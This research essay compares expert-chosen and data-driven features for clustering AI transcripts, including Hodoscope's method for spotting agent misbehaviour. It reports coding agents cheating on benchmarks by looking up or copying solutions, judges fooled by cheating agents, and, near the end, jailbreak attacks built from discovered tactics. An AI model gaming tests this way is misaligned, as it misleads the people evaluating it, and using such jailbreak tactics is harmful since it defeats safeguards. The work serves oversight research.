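One experiment tested whether the categories of a user's messages could predict those of Gemini's reasoning and responses. Prediction mostly failed for the 1,000 most common categories, and the successes tended to be obvious. For example, mentions of programming interfaces in the user's messages predicted web error codes in the response, with an F1 score of 0.89. The failures are hard to interpret because the behaviour may depend on details that the categories don't capture, or the descriptions may be too inconsistent to predict. Because the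 language model has room for only 10 to 20 descriptions, it may mention a behaviour in one transcript and omit it in another.

The method needs no access to Gemini's internals, so anyone with enough transcripts could use it. The researchers published no total cost but considered it more expensive than running a sparse autoencoder, because a language model has to read every part of every transcript and write the descriptions. For comparison, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for a small model to read each conversation and write one short answer. Three readings per transcript with 10 to 20 descriptions each would cost several times more with the same model.

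### Using latents as ready-made descriptions

A sparse autoencoder can also describe texts without anyone writing questions about them. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed texts through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value that each of 65,536 autoencoder latents reached anywhere in each text. Each text is then described by a list of these values, each with a label such as "mentions of dogs". Llama only processes the texts, so they can come from people or from any other model. This very large autoencoder supplies features for a separate clustering method, whereas Venhoff and colleagues used a tiny autoencoder to form the clusters of reasoning steps directly.

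To cluster the texts, Jiang and colleagues recorded only whether each latent was active. They measured the similarity of two texts, with sets of active latents $A$ and $B$, as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

and ran spectral clustering on the results. If one text activates 40 latents, another activates 30, and they share 20, the similarity is 20/50, or 0.4.

Because the latents have labels, a researcher can keep only the relevant ones. For 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, Jiang and colleagues used only the 500 latents whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". They compared the result with two ordinary kinds of embedding, one of which they instructed to represent the reasoning style.

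To test the clusters, they had a language model assign each solution to a cluster using only the cluster descriptions. The table shows how many of each cluster's members the model assigned to their original cluster.

| Features | Cluster | Members returned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | Time, distance and speed | 42% |
| | Costs and purchases | 94% |
| | Counting objects | 98% |
| Embedding with instruction | Time and duration | 52% |
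| | Money | 98% |
| | Counting objects | 88% |
| Latents about reasoning | Procedures using "first" and "then" | 75% |
| | Explanations using "so" and "since" | 55% |
| | Direct calculations in sequence | 73% |

Both ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, even when the instruction asked for reasoning style. The latents grouped them by how the writer presented the solution. Jiang and colleagues confirmed the difference with conductance, the measure that Gordon and colleagues used to find groups with few outside links. When measured with the ordinary embeddings, the latent-based clusters were only slightly tighter than random groups. This shows that the clusters are new, but meaningless clusters would also look random on this test. The evidence that they mean something therefore has to come from the language model's assignments, which were less accurate than those for the clearest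 subject clusters. The names also suggest that some latents may respond to connecting words more than to reasoning, much as a search for "wait" is only a proxy for reflection.

A test with known groups gives stronger support. Jiang and colleagues created 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they focused on the past or the future. By choosing the relevant latents, they could cluster the paragraphs by any one of these properties, while the other embeddings kept grouping them by topic. They avoided silhouette scores because compact, well-separated clusters may not be useful to someone exploring the data.

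Choosing latents with a phrase is much like writing a facet. The researcher still chooses to focus on reasoning style, but can change the phrase and cluster again without having another model reread the texts. But a phrase can only select existing latents, so it can't define a new distinction the way the Stanford team did with consequential tasks.

The token savings that Jiang and colleagues report are for comparing whole sets of texts, not for clustering. In comparisons such as how Grok-4's answers differed from those of nine other models, latents used between an eighth and a half of the tokens that a language model needed. They found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often. For clustering, they say that latents require more computation than ordinary embeddings, because a 70-billion-parameter model has to process every text.

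The latents also limit what this method can find in conversations. The interface accepted at most 2,048 tokens, which would exclude many long conversations. Because the method keeps only each latent's highest value, a single angry sentence counts as much as a conversation that is angry throughout. About 4,000 of the latents also had no label, possibly because Goodfire, the company that trained the autoencoder, had removed many of those related to harmful content, which a researcher looking for misuse would most want to have.

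## Agent actions grouped by summarised intent

A facet, or a phrase for choosing latents, works only if a researcher has some idea of what to look for. But an AI agent may misbehave in a way nobody has thought of, and a developer may have thousands of runs, most too long to read. Developers usually check runs with written rules or a language model as a judge, and both are best at catching problems that someone has already described.

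Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) report in *Hodoscope* that some agents taking SWE-bench, a software repair test, looked up the official solution in records the test's designers had left accessible. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it classified the action as routine. After they described the known problem, it flagged the action immediately. Their post *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026) adds that language-model judges often accepted a cheating agent's justification for its actions.

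Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to find actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others, because they reason that a new kind of misbehaviour will rarely be equally common in every group. The groups can be different models on one test, or one model on different versions of a test. A person then reviews the actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

### Two short lines for each action

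Hodoscope works in five steps.

1. Split each run into actions. An action is one use of a tool, such as running a command or editing a file, together with its result.
2. Have a language model (GPT-5.2) summarise each action in two lines of about ten words. The first says what the agent did, and the second says why.
3. Turn each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers.
4. Place the summaries on a two-dimensional t-SNE map.
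5. Highlight the regions of the map where one group's actions are denser than the others'.

The second step is effectively the choice of features. The raw text of an action is full of file names, function names and program output, so embedding it would tend to group actions by project. Zhong and colleagues wanted to group actions by purpose instead, so they prompted the model to leave out project-specific names, ignore the content of successful output, and say when an action failed.

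For example, suppose an agent displays 21 lines of a file from Django, a web programming project. The prompt recommends the summary "Read a range of lines from a source file", with the motive of inspecting the surrounding logic. It rules out mentioning the registry code and cache clearing in those lines, so an agent reading part of a mathematics library should get nearly the same summary. In effect, the model fills in the same single facet for every action.

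The researchers tuned the prompt on 19 hand-picked actions. Some did the same thing in different projects or with different tools, while others were clearly different, such as running tests and backing up a file. The researchers revised the prompt until similar actions had similar embeddings and different actions did not. They therefore decided in advance what should count as the same behaviour, but not which behaviours were bad. None of the 19 actions involved cheating, and all came from one of the three tests they later used, so this tuning can't explain the results on the other two.

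*Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on another tool for clustering agent steps, provides independent evidence that clustering raw text groups steps by subject. Four models had judged whether 2,737 warnings from a code scanner were real, taking 87,140 steps in all. Dar first used text patterns to sort the steps by tool and by the agent's stated purpose, which gave 29 groups, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. Dar then kept the division by tool but ran k-means on embeddings of the unsummarised steps. The resulting clusters mostly reflected what the code was about, such as database queries or redirects.

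The subject groups were also useful because they showed that all four models were right only about a quarter of the time on web-page code and network security, but nearly always right about third-party code. Summaries that left out the subject would have hidden this pattern.

They could also hide some kinds of misbehaviour. In one of Dar's cases, a cluster revealed that agents were investigating things outside the target a user had set. A summary like "Read lines from a source file" doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to read that file. The second line of the summary may not help, because the model has to guess the agent's motive from a single action and its result.

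### Where one group is denser

To compare groups, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions fill every part of the map. It places a small smooth hump on each point and adds the humps together, scaled so that every group has the same total. The density difference for group $g$ at a point $p$ is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat f_g(p)$ is the group's density at that point and $K$ is the number of groups. If three groups have densities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01, the difference for the first is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, and the tool colours that region red. For the second group it is 0.05 − 0.155 = −0.105, which appears in blue.

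A reviewer can explore the map freely or follow a suggested reading order. The order starts with the action in the most distinctive region. After that, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\text{score}(i) = w_i \, \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

Here $w_i$ is a weight that rises with the density difference, $S$ is the set of actions already picked, and the distance is measured on the map. Multiplying by the distance stops the list from showing one cluster over and over.

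Zhong and colleagues compared t-SNE with four other mapping methods and chose it because its clusters looked the most interpretable. Interpretability is a reasonable criterion for a tool people have to use, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because such maps can badly distort distances. Any distortion also affects the density differences. A false cluster would mainly waste a reviewer's time, since the reviewer reads the actions before drawing conclusions. But if the map scattered a real cluster, the reviewer might never notice it.

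### How soon a reviewer reaches the problem

The researchers tried Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three tests:

- Commit0, in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. They compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models.
- ImpossibleBench, whose tasks have no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating. They compared GPT-5's runs on these tasks with its runs on the ordinary versions.
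- SWE-bench, where they compared iQuest-Coder-V1, a model known to have benefited from the exposed solutions, with four others.

They then used a strict rule to identify clear cases of misbehaviour and measured how far down the reading order the first one came. The table gives the average position and standard deviation over ten repeats, each with a random half of the actions and a new map.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
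|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| With older, weaker models | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

The results for random order depend on how common the misbehaviour was. It made up 17.3 per cent of the target group's actions on Commit0 (about one in 6), 1.1 per cent on ImpossibleBench (about one in 89) and 3.3 per cent on SWE-bench (about one in 30). The full method reached the misbehaviour between 6 and 23 times sooner than random order did.

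Summaries made a large difference on SWE-bench, where the method did no better than random order without them. This is good evidence that summarising helps, but the other two tests only hint at it, because the changes there, from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 8, are within the spread between repeats. How well the summaries are written seems to matter less than the removal of detail, because replacing the summariser and the embedding model with weaker ones from 2024 hardly changed the results. Using weaker models could make the method much cheaper than the $35 it cost to process 11,855 actions with the default models.

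Comparing groups helped mostly on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, reading the densest parts of the target group's map worked about as well, probably because the misbehaviour was common enough to form its own dense cluster.

In the HDBSCAN comparison, the researchers looked for outliers by clustering the other groups' actions on the map, then ranking the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. They used the known answers to choose the best minimum cluster size for each test, but HDBSCAN still did worse than Hodoscope on all three tests and worse than random order on SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues explain that this ranking doesn't distinguish a single odd action from a large cluster found in only one group. However, the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary clustering because it used the flat map rather than the full embeddings.

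These positions show when a reviewer would see a case of misbehaviour, but the reviewer might not recognise it. The action that Claude called routine might also look routine to a tired person. The ranking also assumes that the reviewer has picked the right group. Someone who didn't suspect a particular model among the 15 on Commit0 would have 15 lists to check, although reading the first few actions on each would still be quick.

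Zhong and colleagues needed less than ten minutes and no more than 12 actions for each finding. But two of the three findings were rediscoveries, and two of the three researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like. Commit0 is the best test of the tool because nobody had reported its flaw before.

### Scores before and after the fix

On Commit0, the map showed a cluster of actions that was unusually dense for MiniMax-M2.5. The agent had been copying the removed code from the project's stored history. The researchers told the organisations responsible, which fixed the problem and ran the test again. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) gives the results from OpenHands, which publishes a ranking of coding agents based partly on Commit0.

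| Model | Old score | New score | Old running time | New running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

This is stronger evidence than a sensible-looking label because it tests what the category implies. If MiniMax-M2.5 had been copying answers, it should do worse and take longer once it could no longer copy them, and it did both. Neubig adds that the benchmark's setup was at fault, not the model, which remains capable on other tests.

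The evidence for the other four models is weaker. All the scores are multiples of 6.25 per cent, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 passed five fewer tasks than before, and the others passed two fewer each. A model could easily drop two tasks by chance when it repeats a test, and both accounts list only models whose scores fell. MiniMax-M2.1 also took more than three times as long as before, which supports the same explanation, but DeepSeek got faster.

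Once a person has recognised a behaviour, a judge can look for it elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues tested this by adding six examples from Hodoscope's clusters to a prompt for detecting cheating on ImpossibleBench. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with cheating gets a higher score than a randomly chosen run without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

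The examples helped two weaker judges, raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.619 to 0.684 and GPT-4.1's from 0.679 to 0.712. But the score of the strongest judge, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 0.967 to 0.926. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught 58 per cent of the cheating, down from 86 per cent without the examples. The researchers suggest that the examples may have narrowed its focus to particular tricks, despite a note in the prompt that the list was incomplete.

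*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts at this later stage. A user describes an unwanted behaviour, and the system finds examples of it in recorded sessions and turns them into tests for other models. It built 107 sets of tests from a collection of 252,557 sessions. The system is useful for measuring a known problem, but someone has to find the problem first.

### What a comparison between groups misses

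Hodoscope's main signal is the difference in density between groups of runs, so it needs at least two groups. If every group misbehaves equally often, that difference is close to zero and the map highlights something else. Misbehaviour that occurs in a single run may be too rare to form a visible cluster. Many of the differences Hodoscope highlights will be harmless, such as one model's preferred way of debugging.

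The results also depend on which groups the researcher compares. Dar scored pairs of runs on how similar their mixes of behaviours were, with 1 meaning identical. Two models working on the same warning scored 0.58 on average, but one model working on two different warnings scored only 0.29. If the groups had been given different tasks, much of what Hodoscope highlighted might just reflect the tasks.

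The software that connects a model to its tools may have a similar effect. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) recorded which kinds of action could follow which in customer-service runs by four models. A single diagram of these steps could reproduce every model's runs, and the researchers concluded that the software and tasks shape the structure of behaviour more than the model does. But a run fits the diagram if each pair of neighbouring actions appears in it, however rare that pair is. The four models could still differ in how often they took particular actions, which a density difference measures.

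Ordinary clustering can sometimes find the problems that all groups share. In another of Dar's cases, a cluster of failed searches led engineers to a faulty tool that reported no matches for valid searches. Success rates had not revealed the fault because the agents often found another way to finish the task. The number and similarity of the failures revealed it. Dar presents these cases as anecdotes and does not measure how many clusters people had to read to find them.

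### Features that predict success

Descriptions of agent runs can also be used to predict which runs will succeed. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) compares three kinds of features for this purpose. Its method learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, whereas Hodoscope uses no labels. Predicting success can conflict with Hodoscope's aim. Before the fix to Commit0, a run that copied the original code counted as a success, so a good predictor would have associated copying with success.

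Gill and colleagues embedded every action and every response from the agent's surroundings, then described each run in three ways:

- Pooled features average all the embeddings in the run, which discards their order.
- Clustered features come from running HDBSCAN on the steps of all the runs at one task. Each run becomes a sequence of cluster numbers.
- Learned features come from Precog-RM, a small transformer trained on many tasks to place successful and failed runs of the same task far apart.

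For a new task, Precog-RM averages the features of a few known successes and a few known failures to get two centres. If a run is at distance $d_s$ from the success centre and $d_f$ from the failure centre, its estimated probability of success is

$$\hat p = \frac{e^{-d_s}}{e^{-d_s} + e^{-d_f}}$$

A run at distance 1 from the successes and 2 from the failures gets a probability of 0.73.

The researchers tested three models on customer service (Tau2-Bench), software function calling (BFCLv3) and medical diagnosis (AgentClinic). They used only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, with about 33 labelled runs per task. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of feature, using the best-performing classifier for the pooled and clustered features.

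| Test | Model | Pooled | Clustered | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.928 | 0.868 | 0.950 |
| | Qwen3-80B | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| BFCLv3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.876 |
| | Qwen3-80B | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 0.927 | 0.948 | 0.873 |
| AgentClinic | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.777 |
| | Qwen3-80B | 0.849 | 0.792 | 0.865 |
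| | GPT-5-mini | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.781 |

The learned features came first in seven of the nine rows and nearly tied for first in an eighth. The exception was GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3, where the order of the steps seems to matter and Precog-RM ignores it. The overall lead is small, as learned features averaged 0.88, pooled features 0.87 and clustered features 0.85. Replacing thousands of numbers per step with a single cluster number therefore lost little information about success, except on AgentClinic.

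Learned features have a larger advantage when labels are scarce. With one success and one failure per task, they scored 0.871 on Tau2-Bench, against 0.751 for the best pooled features and 0.705 for clustered features. The clusters differ for every task, so a classifier that uses them has to learn from scratch each time, while Precog-RM carries over what it learned from earlier tasks.

It carries over only to similar tasks, however. When Gill and colleagues trained Precog-RM on some tests and used it on another, it did no better than the same network with random weights, and often worse. On Tau2-Bench, for example, versions trained elsewhere scored 0.763 to 0.816, compared with 0.829 for the random network.

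Adding information could also make the clustered features worse. Qwen3-80B was the only one of the three models with visible reasoning. When the researchers added embeddings of this reasoning to each step on Tau2-Bench, the score for clustered features fell from 0.916 to 0.852, while the score for pooled features barely changed. Reasoning alone predicted success fairly well, but it added little information beyond the actions and responses, and it changed which steps HDBSCAN grouped together.

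Simple features chosen by people can contain some of the same information. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), twelve rule-based features of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it repeated itself or checked its work before finishing, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74. On the same runs, features recording the type of task and the skills that appeared scored 0.48 to 0.56, about the same as guessing.

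In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) selected features to find lasting differences between models. They started with 318 measurements of agents' actions and language and kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. This is sensible for describing a model's general style, but it would probably have discarded measurements that captured the copying on Commit0, because that behaviour depended on a flaw in one test.

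## What expert-chosen and data-driven features each gain and lose

In all six cases, people made some of the choices behind the features, and a model or an algorithm determined the rest. The table lists one main method from each case.

| Item | Features | Who or what chose them | Made visible | Hid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moment of a simulated rat's movement (Merel and colleagues) | 60 measures of posture and of movement at 1 to 25 hertz | Researchers chose the joints and frequencies; principal component analysis combined them | Recognisable actions such as rearing and running | Patterns that take longer than a second |
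| One predicted token (Gordon and colleagues) | 32 susceptibilities | Researchers chose the model components; the model's responses supplied the numbers | Different uses of one token, such as opening and closing quotation marks | How strongly the model responds overall, which the researchers subtracted |
| A sentence of reasoning (Venhoff and colleagues) | Activations at one layer, averaged over the sentence | Researchers chose the unit and the layer; the model's training determined the rest | Kinds of step that nobody had listed in advance | Changes of purpose within a sentence |
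| A short answer (Cho and colleagues) | An embedding and an attribution vector | Researchers chose the two descriptions and their weights; existing networks supplied the numbers | Answers with similar meanings that depend on different latents | The effect of an answer's early words on its later ones |
| A conversation (Tamkin and colleagues) | The embedding of an answer to a written question | Researchers wrote the question; a language model answered it | Abuse that showed up only across many accounts | Whatever the question didn't cover |
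| An agent's action (Zhong and colleagues) | The embedding of a two-line summary | Researchers tuned the prompt; a language model wrote the summaries | Agents copying removed code from a project's history | The subject of the work, and often whether the agent had permission |

Even the features that look most data-driven depend on decisions that researchers couldn't make from the data. Venhoff and colleagues decided that a sentence was the right unit, that one layer was enough, and that between 5 and 50 latents were worth trying. Gordon and colleagues removed the overall strength of each response because they cared more about the pattern across components. Hodoscope's summaries leave out project names because of an instruction in the prompt.

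The decisions behind data-driven features are harder to inspect than an expert's choice of which joints to track. Readers of a study that measured an animal's posture and movement can ask why it didn't also measure what the animal was looking at. But when the features come from the middle layer of a network, readers can't tell what that layer emphasises, and the researchers may not know either.

### What each kind does best

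Expert-chosen features are easy to read. If a cluster of agent runs has a high count of edits to test files, a reader can tell most of what the runs have in common from the feature's name. These features are also usually quick to compute. A program can count edits almost instantly, while susceptibilities can take days. Two laboratories can also count the same thing in different models, whereas the activations of two models may not even have the same number of entries.

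Expert-chosen features also make it easier to learn from a failure. If examples of the four habits they chose hadn't helped a model to improve, Gandhi and colleagues would have had good reason to doubt that the habits mattered. But when an experiment with a cluster of activations fails, the idea, the cluster or the cluster's name could be wrong.

But people can only measure what they have thought of. Before anyone knew that agents were copying code on Commit0, a researcher could have recorded each run's steps, errors and test edits but not whether the agent read the project's history.

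Data-driven features are most valuable where experts have little experience to draw on. Biologists have watched rats for generations, but nobody has comparable experience of how a language model predicts a closing bracket. Another reason to avoid a fixed list, given by Zhong and colleagues, is that what counts as misbehaviour can vary between deployments.

The main danger of data-driven features is that the clusters may differ mostly in uninteresting ways. Embeddings tend to follow topic, attribution vectors seem to follow wording and format, and many measures of reasoning could follow length. Researchers may not notice this until they read the members of a cluster, and even then a plausible name for the cluster can keep them from noticing. Data-driven features still need expert judgement, but mostly at the end, when someone has to work out what the numbers were measuring.

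Expert-chosen features are usually the better starting point for testing a specific suspicion. Data-driven features are usually better for a first look at unfamiliar material, as long as someone checks whether the clusters just reflect topic, length or format before naming them.

### Why counting every property doesn't help

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that researchers can't avoid deciding which properties matter by including every possible property and counting them all equally. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that a duckling and a swan are exactly as similar as two swans.

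Three of the invented agent runs show why. Run A was short and left the tests unchanged, run B was short and changed them, and run C was long and left them unchanged. Joining these descriptions with "and" and "or" gives eight properties, each true of a different set of runs.

| Property | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and short (impossible) | no | no | no |
| Short and left the tests unchanged | yes | no | no |
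| Changed the tests | no | yes | no |
| Long | no | no | yes |
| Short | yes | yes | no |
| Left the tests unchanged | yes | no | yes |
| Long or changed the tests | no | yes | yes |
| Long or short | yes | yes | yes |

Any two of A, B and C have the same answer for four of the eight properties, so no pair is more alike than any other.

The same is true of any number of items. With $n$ items there are $2^n$ possible sets, and each property amounts to one of them. To compare A with B, we can pair each set that includes A with the same set without A. In each pair, there is exactly one set that either includes both A and B or leaves both out, so A and B agree on half of all the properties, or $2^{n-1}$. The argument works for any other two items.

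Treating "short" as a real property and "long or changed the tests" as a contrivance gives some properties more weight than others. Most people would do this, but it is hard to find a rule for it that doesn't depend on the vocabulary they started with. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, puts the theorem in the same class as a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. "Grue" sounds contrived because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need a date to define "green".

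Simple properties cause trouble too. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out in 1985 that plums and lawnmowers share an endless number of them, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms and weighing less than 10,001 kilograms. Adding more features therefore doesn't bring a researcher closer to a neutral set.

The theorem implies that someone or something has to favour certain properties before two items can be more alike than two others. It doesn't show that any particular result is wrong, because no real study gives a clustering program every possible property. With activations, much of this selection happens during training. A language model represents distinctions that helped it predict text, which may not be the ones a safety researcher needs.

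### Clusters for a purpose

Hennig agrees that people construct categories but doesn't think this makes clustering arbitrary. Hennig thinks clustering is scientific when researchers state openly what they want from their clusters and why their features and methods suit that aim.

Different aims call for different clusters. If a website represents each group of pictures with a single image, every picture should be close to the centre of its group. Someone identifying species may have to accept large differences within a group, because a species can vary a lot. In research on social class, the variables a study uses determine what kind of class it can find. Marx defined classes by who owned the means of production, while other researchers have used occupation, education, wealth or patterns of social contact.

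Even after the features are fixed, the right number of clusters depends on the purpose of the clustering. Hennig gives an example with data drawn from a mixture of five bell-shaped distributions. Someone who wants to recover those distributions should look for five clusters. Someone who wants each cluster to be a peak in the data should look for four, and someone who wants separate dense regions can find three with a suitable cut-off.

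Hennig says that researchers should choose variables for their relevance to the research question, not because they produce a clustering the researchers want to promote. But researchers often discover what they wanted only when they see the results. Some of those Hennig advised realised that small clusters were useless to them only after their method had produced some. Researchers can reasonably change the analysis at that point, but they will normally need to confirm the new version on new data.

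The best reply to the argument against neutrality is that some groupings predict and explain more than others, whoever chose them. The columns of the periodic table help chemists predict how elements react, while grouping elements by the first letter of their names would not. Hennig allows for this, drawing on the philosopher Hasok Chang, who takes reality to be whatever isn't subject to one's will. On this view, people construct categories, but experience can make some of them very hard to give up. Hennig adds that philosophers and scientists still dispute even the standard examples, such as species and elements.

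The ugly duckling theorem doesn't conflict with this reply, because Watanabe's proof counts properties without considering whether one helps to predict another. On Commit0, the category "copied the removed code" correctly implied that a model's score would fall once the copying was blocked. A category based on command length probably wouldn't have implied anything like that.

Predictive value still depends on what someone wants to predict. In Dar's study of code warnings, clusters based on the subject of the code showed where the models were likely to be wrong. Clusters based on the agent's purpose would presumably predict its next action better. So a data-driven category can be better than the alternatives for a given job, but it isn't objective merely because no person picked the features.

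### Letting an algorithm pick the features

Statisticians have developed many methods for selecting features automatically. Some methods score each feature before clustering, and others cluster on many subsets of features and keep the subset that gives the best result. Sparse k-means, which Daniela Witten and Robert Tibshirani published in 2010, chooses the features and the clusters together.

When the real groups in a dataset differ on only a few of many features, the irrelevant features add noise to every distance and can hide the groups. The well-known measurements of 150 irises from three species show this effect on a small scale. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is a common measure of agreement between two groupings. It is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. K-means on all four measurements gives an ARI of 0.73 against the species. Using petal width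 alone raises the ARI to 0.89, while using sepal width alone gives only 0.15.

As Witten and Tibshirani, in *KMeansSparseCluster*, the manual for their software, state it, the method looks for the clusters $C_1,\dots,C_K$ and feature weights $w$ that solve

$$\max\ \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{BCSS}_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w\rVert_2 \le 1,\quad \lVert w\rVert_1 \le s,\quad w_j \ge 0$$

$\mathrm{BCSS}_j$ is the between-cluster sum of squares for feature $j$, which is the feature's total variation minus the variation within clusters. It is large when the clusters have very different averages on that feature. $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and limiting it stops the program from improving the total just by increasing every weight. $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights. The user sets its limit, $s$, above 1, and a small $s$ forces most weights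 to zero. The program finds the best clusters for the current weights, then the best weights for those clusters, and repeats.

This works well in the situation it was built for. The manual's example has 50 items and 70 features of random noise, with 1 added to 20 of the features for half of the items. Only those 20 features distinguish the two groups, so the features that best separate the items are also the relevant ones.

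With real data they can differ, because the formula doesn't measure relevance. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 100 agent runs tampered with the tests, and describes each run by five standardised features. The features measure three unrelated things, and each feature has a total variation of 100.

- The project's programming language divides the runs perfectly in two, so clusters based on it have a BCSS of 100.
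- Three measures of run length rise and fall together. Clusters based on length have a BCSS of 60 on each.
- Edits to test files vary more gradually, and clusters based on them have a BCSS of 40.

Ordinary k-means weights all features equally, so it clusters by length, which scores 180 in total, against 100 for language and 40 for edits. Sparse k-means can put all its weight on one feature, which gives language a score of 100. The score for length is 60 times the sum of the weights on its three features. That sum can't exceed $s$, and the limit on $\lVert w\rVert_2$ caps it at about 1.73. Length therefore scores higher than language when $s$ is above 1.67, and its score reaches at most 104.

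The researcher's choice of $s$ determines whether the method selects language or length, and it selects test edits in neither case. A companion function helps to choose $s$ by comparing the result with shuffled copies of the data, but this also tests how well the features separate the runs, not whether the separation matters. The researcher could solve the problem by removing language and length first, but that would be an expert's choice of features. This difficulty isn't apparent in the iris example, because botanists had already identified the species and it is easy to see which measurement recovers them.

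### Discovered features against an expert list

Few studies have compared the two kinds of features on the same task. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more direct tests, in which one language model discovered features that another then used to rate answers. Each feature starts as a statement that is true or false of a text, and the method finds these statements in three stages.

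1. GPT-4o compares each text with five random others and proposes five features that set it apart.
2. K-means groups the features by their embeddings to remove duplicates. The program keeps one random feature from each group, and then only those that are true of at least 5 per cent of the texts.
3. The program adds features one at a time. It always picks the one that most improves a smaller model's ability to predict the texts when it is told which features are true of them.

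The third stage measures prediction by perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Bigr)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$. If it gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Lower is better, and the program averages the figure over all the texts.

Bravansky and colleagues used the features to predict which of two answers people would prefer. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 on every feature, and they trained a simple linear model on the ratings. They compared their features with 14 that experts had written for an earlier study, using HH-RLHF, a data set of machine-written answers, and SHP, a data set of answers written by people. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picked the answer that people preferred. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's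 choice from several new answers to a random answer from the same set.

| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 from experts | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

With 14 features each, the experts' list was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the discovered features on HH-RLHF and practically tied with them on SHP. The discovered features did better only on SHP, and only when there were 50 of them. Bravansky and colleagues conclude that the discovered features were more accurate overall, which is too broad. A fairer reading is that the experts' list achieved more accuracy per feature, while the automatic method could easily produce more features.

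Using more discovered features didn't always help, either. On SHP, going from 14 to 50 features raised accuracy but lowered the win rate from 68.5 to 55 per cent. The most robust model on that data set, the one whose ratings changed least when it learned from different examples, used only five features. Bravansky and colleagues suspect that the larger sets fitted noise in people's preferences.

The discovery still involved some human judgement. It started from 1,000 answers that people had preferred, and the researchers dropped features on which the ratings hardly varied.

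In a second test, which looked for the tactics people use to get round a model's safety rules, the 5 per cent threshold may have removed useful features. Bravansky and colleagues found that attacks built from their 20 discovered features succeeded about as often as attacks built from 500 clusters of tactics that GPT-4 had extracted from people's attempts (71.1 against 69.2 per cent on GPT-4o, for example). But on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the 20 features were worse at finding five different attacks that worked (60.6 against 71.2 per cent). The researchers think this is because Gemini is vulnerable to unusual tactics, which the threshold removed; data-driven methods can miss rare behaviour, just as experts can miss behaviour they don't expect.

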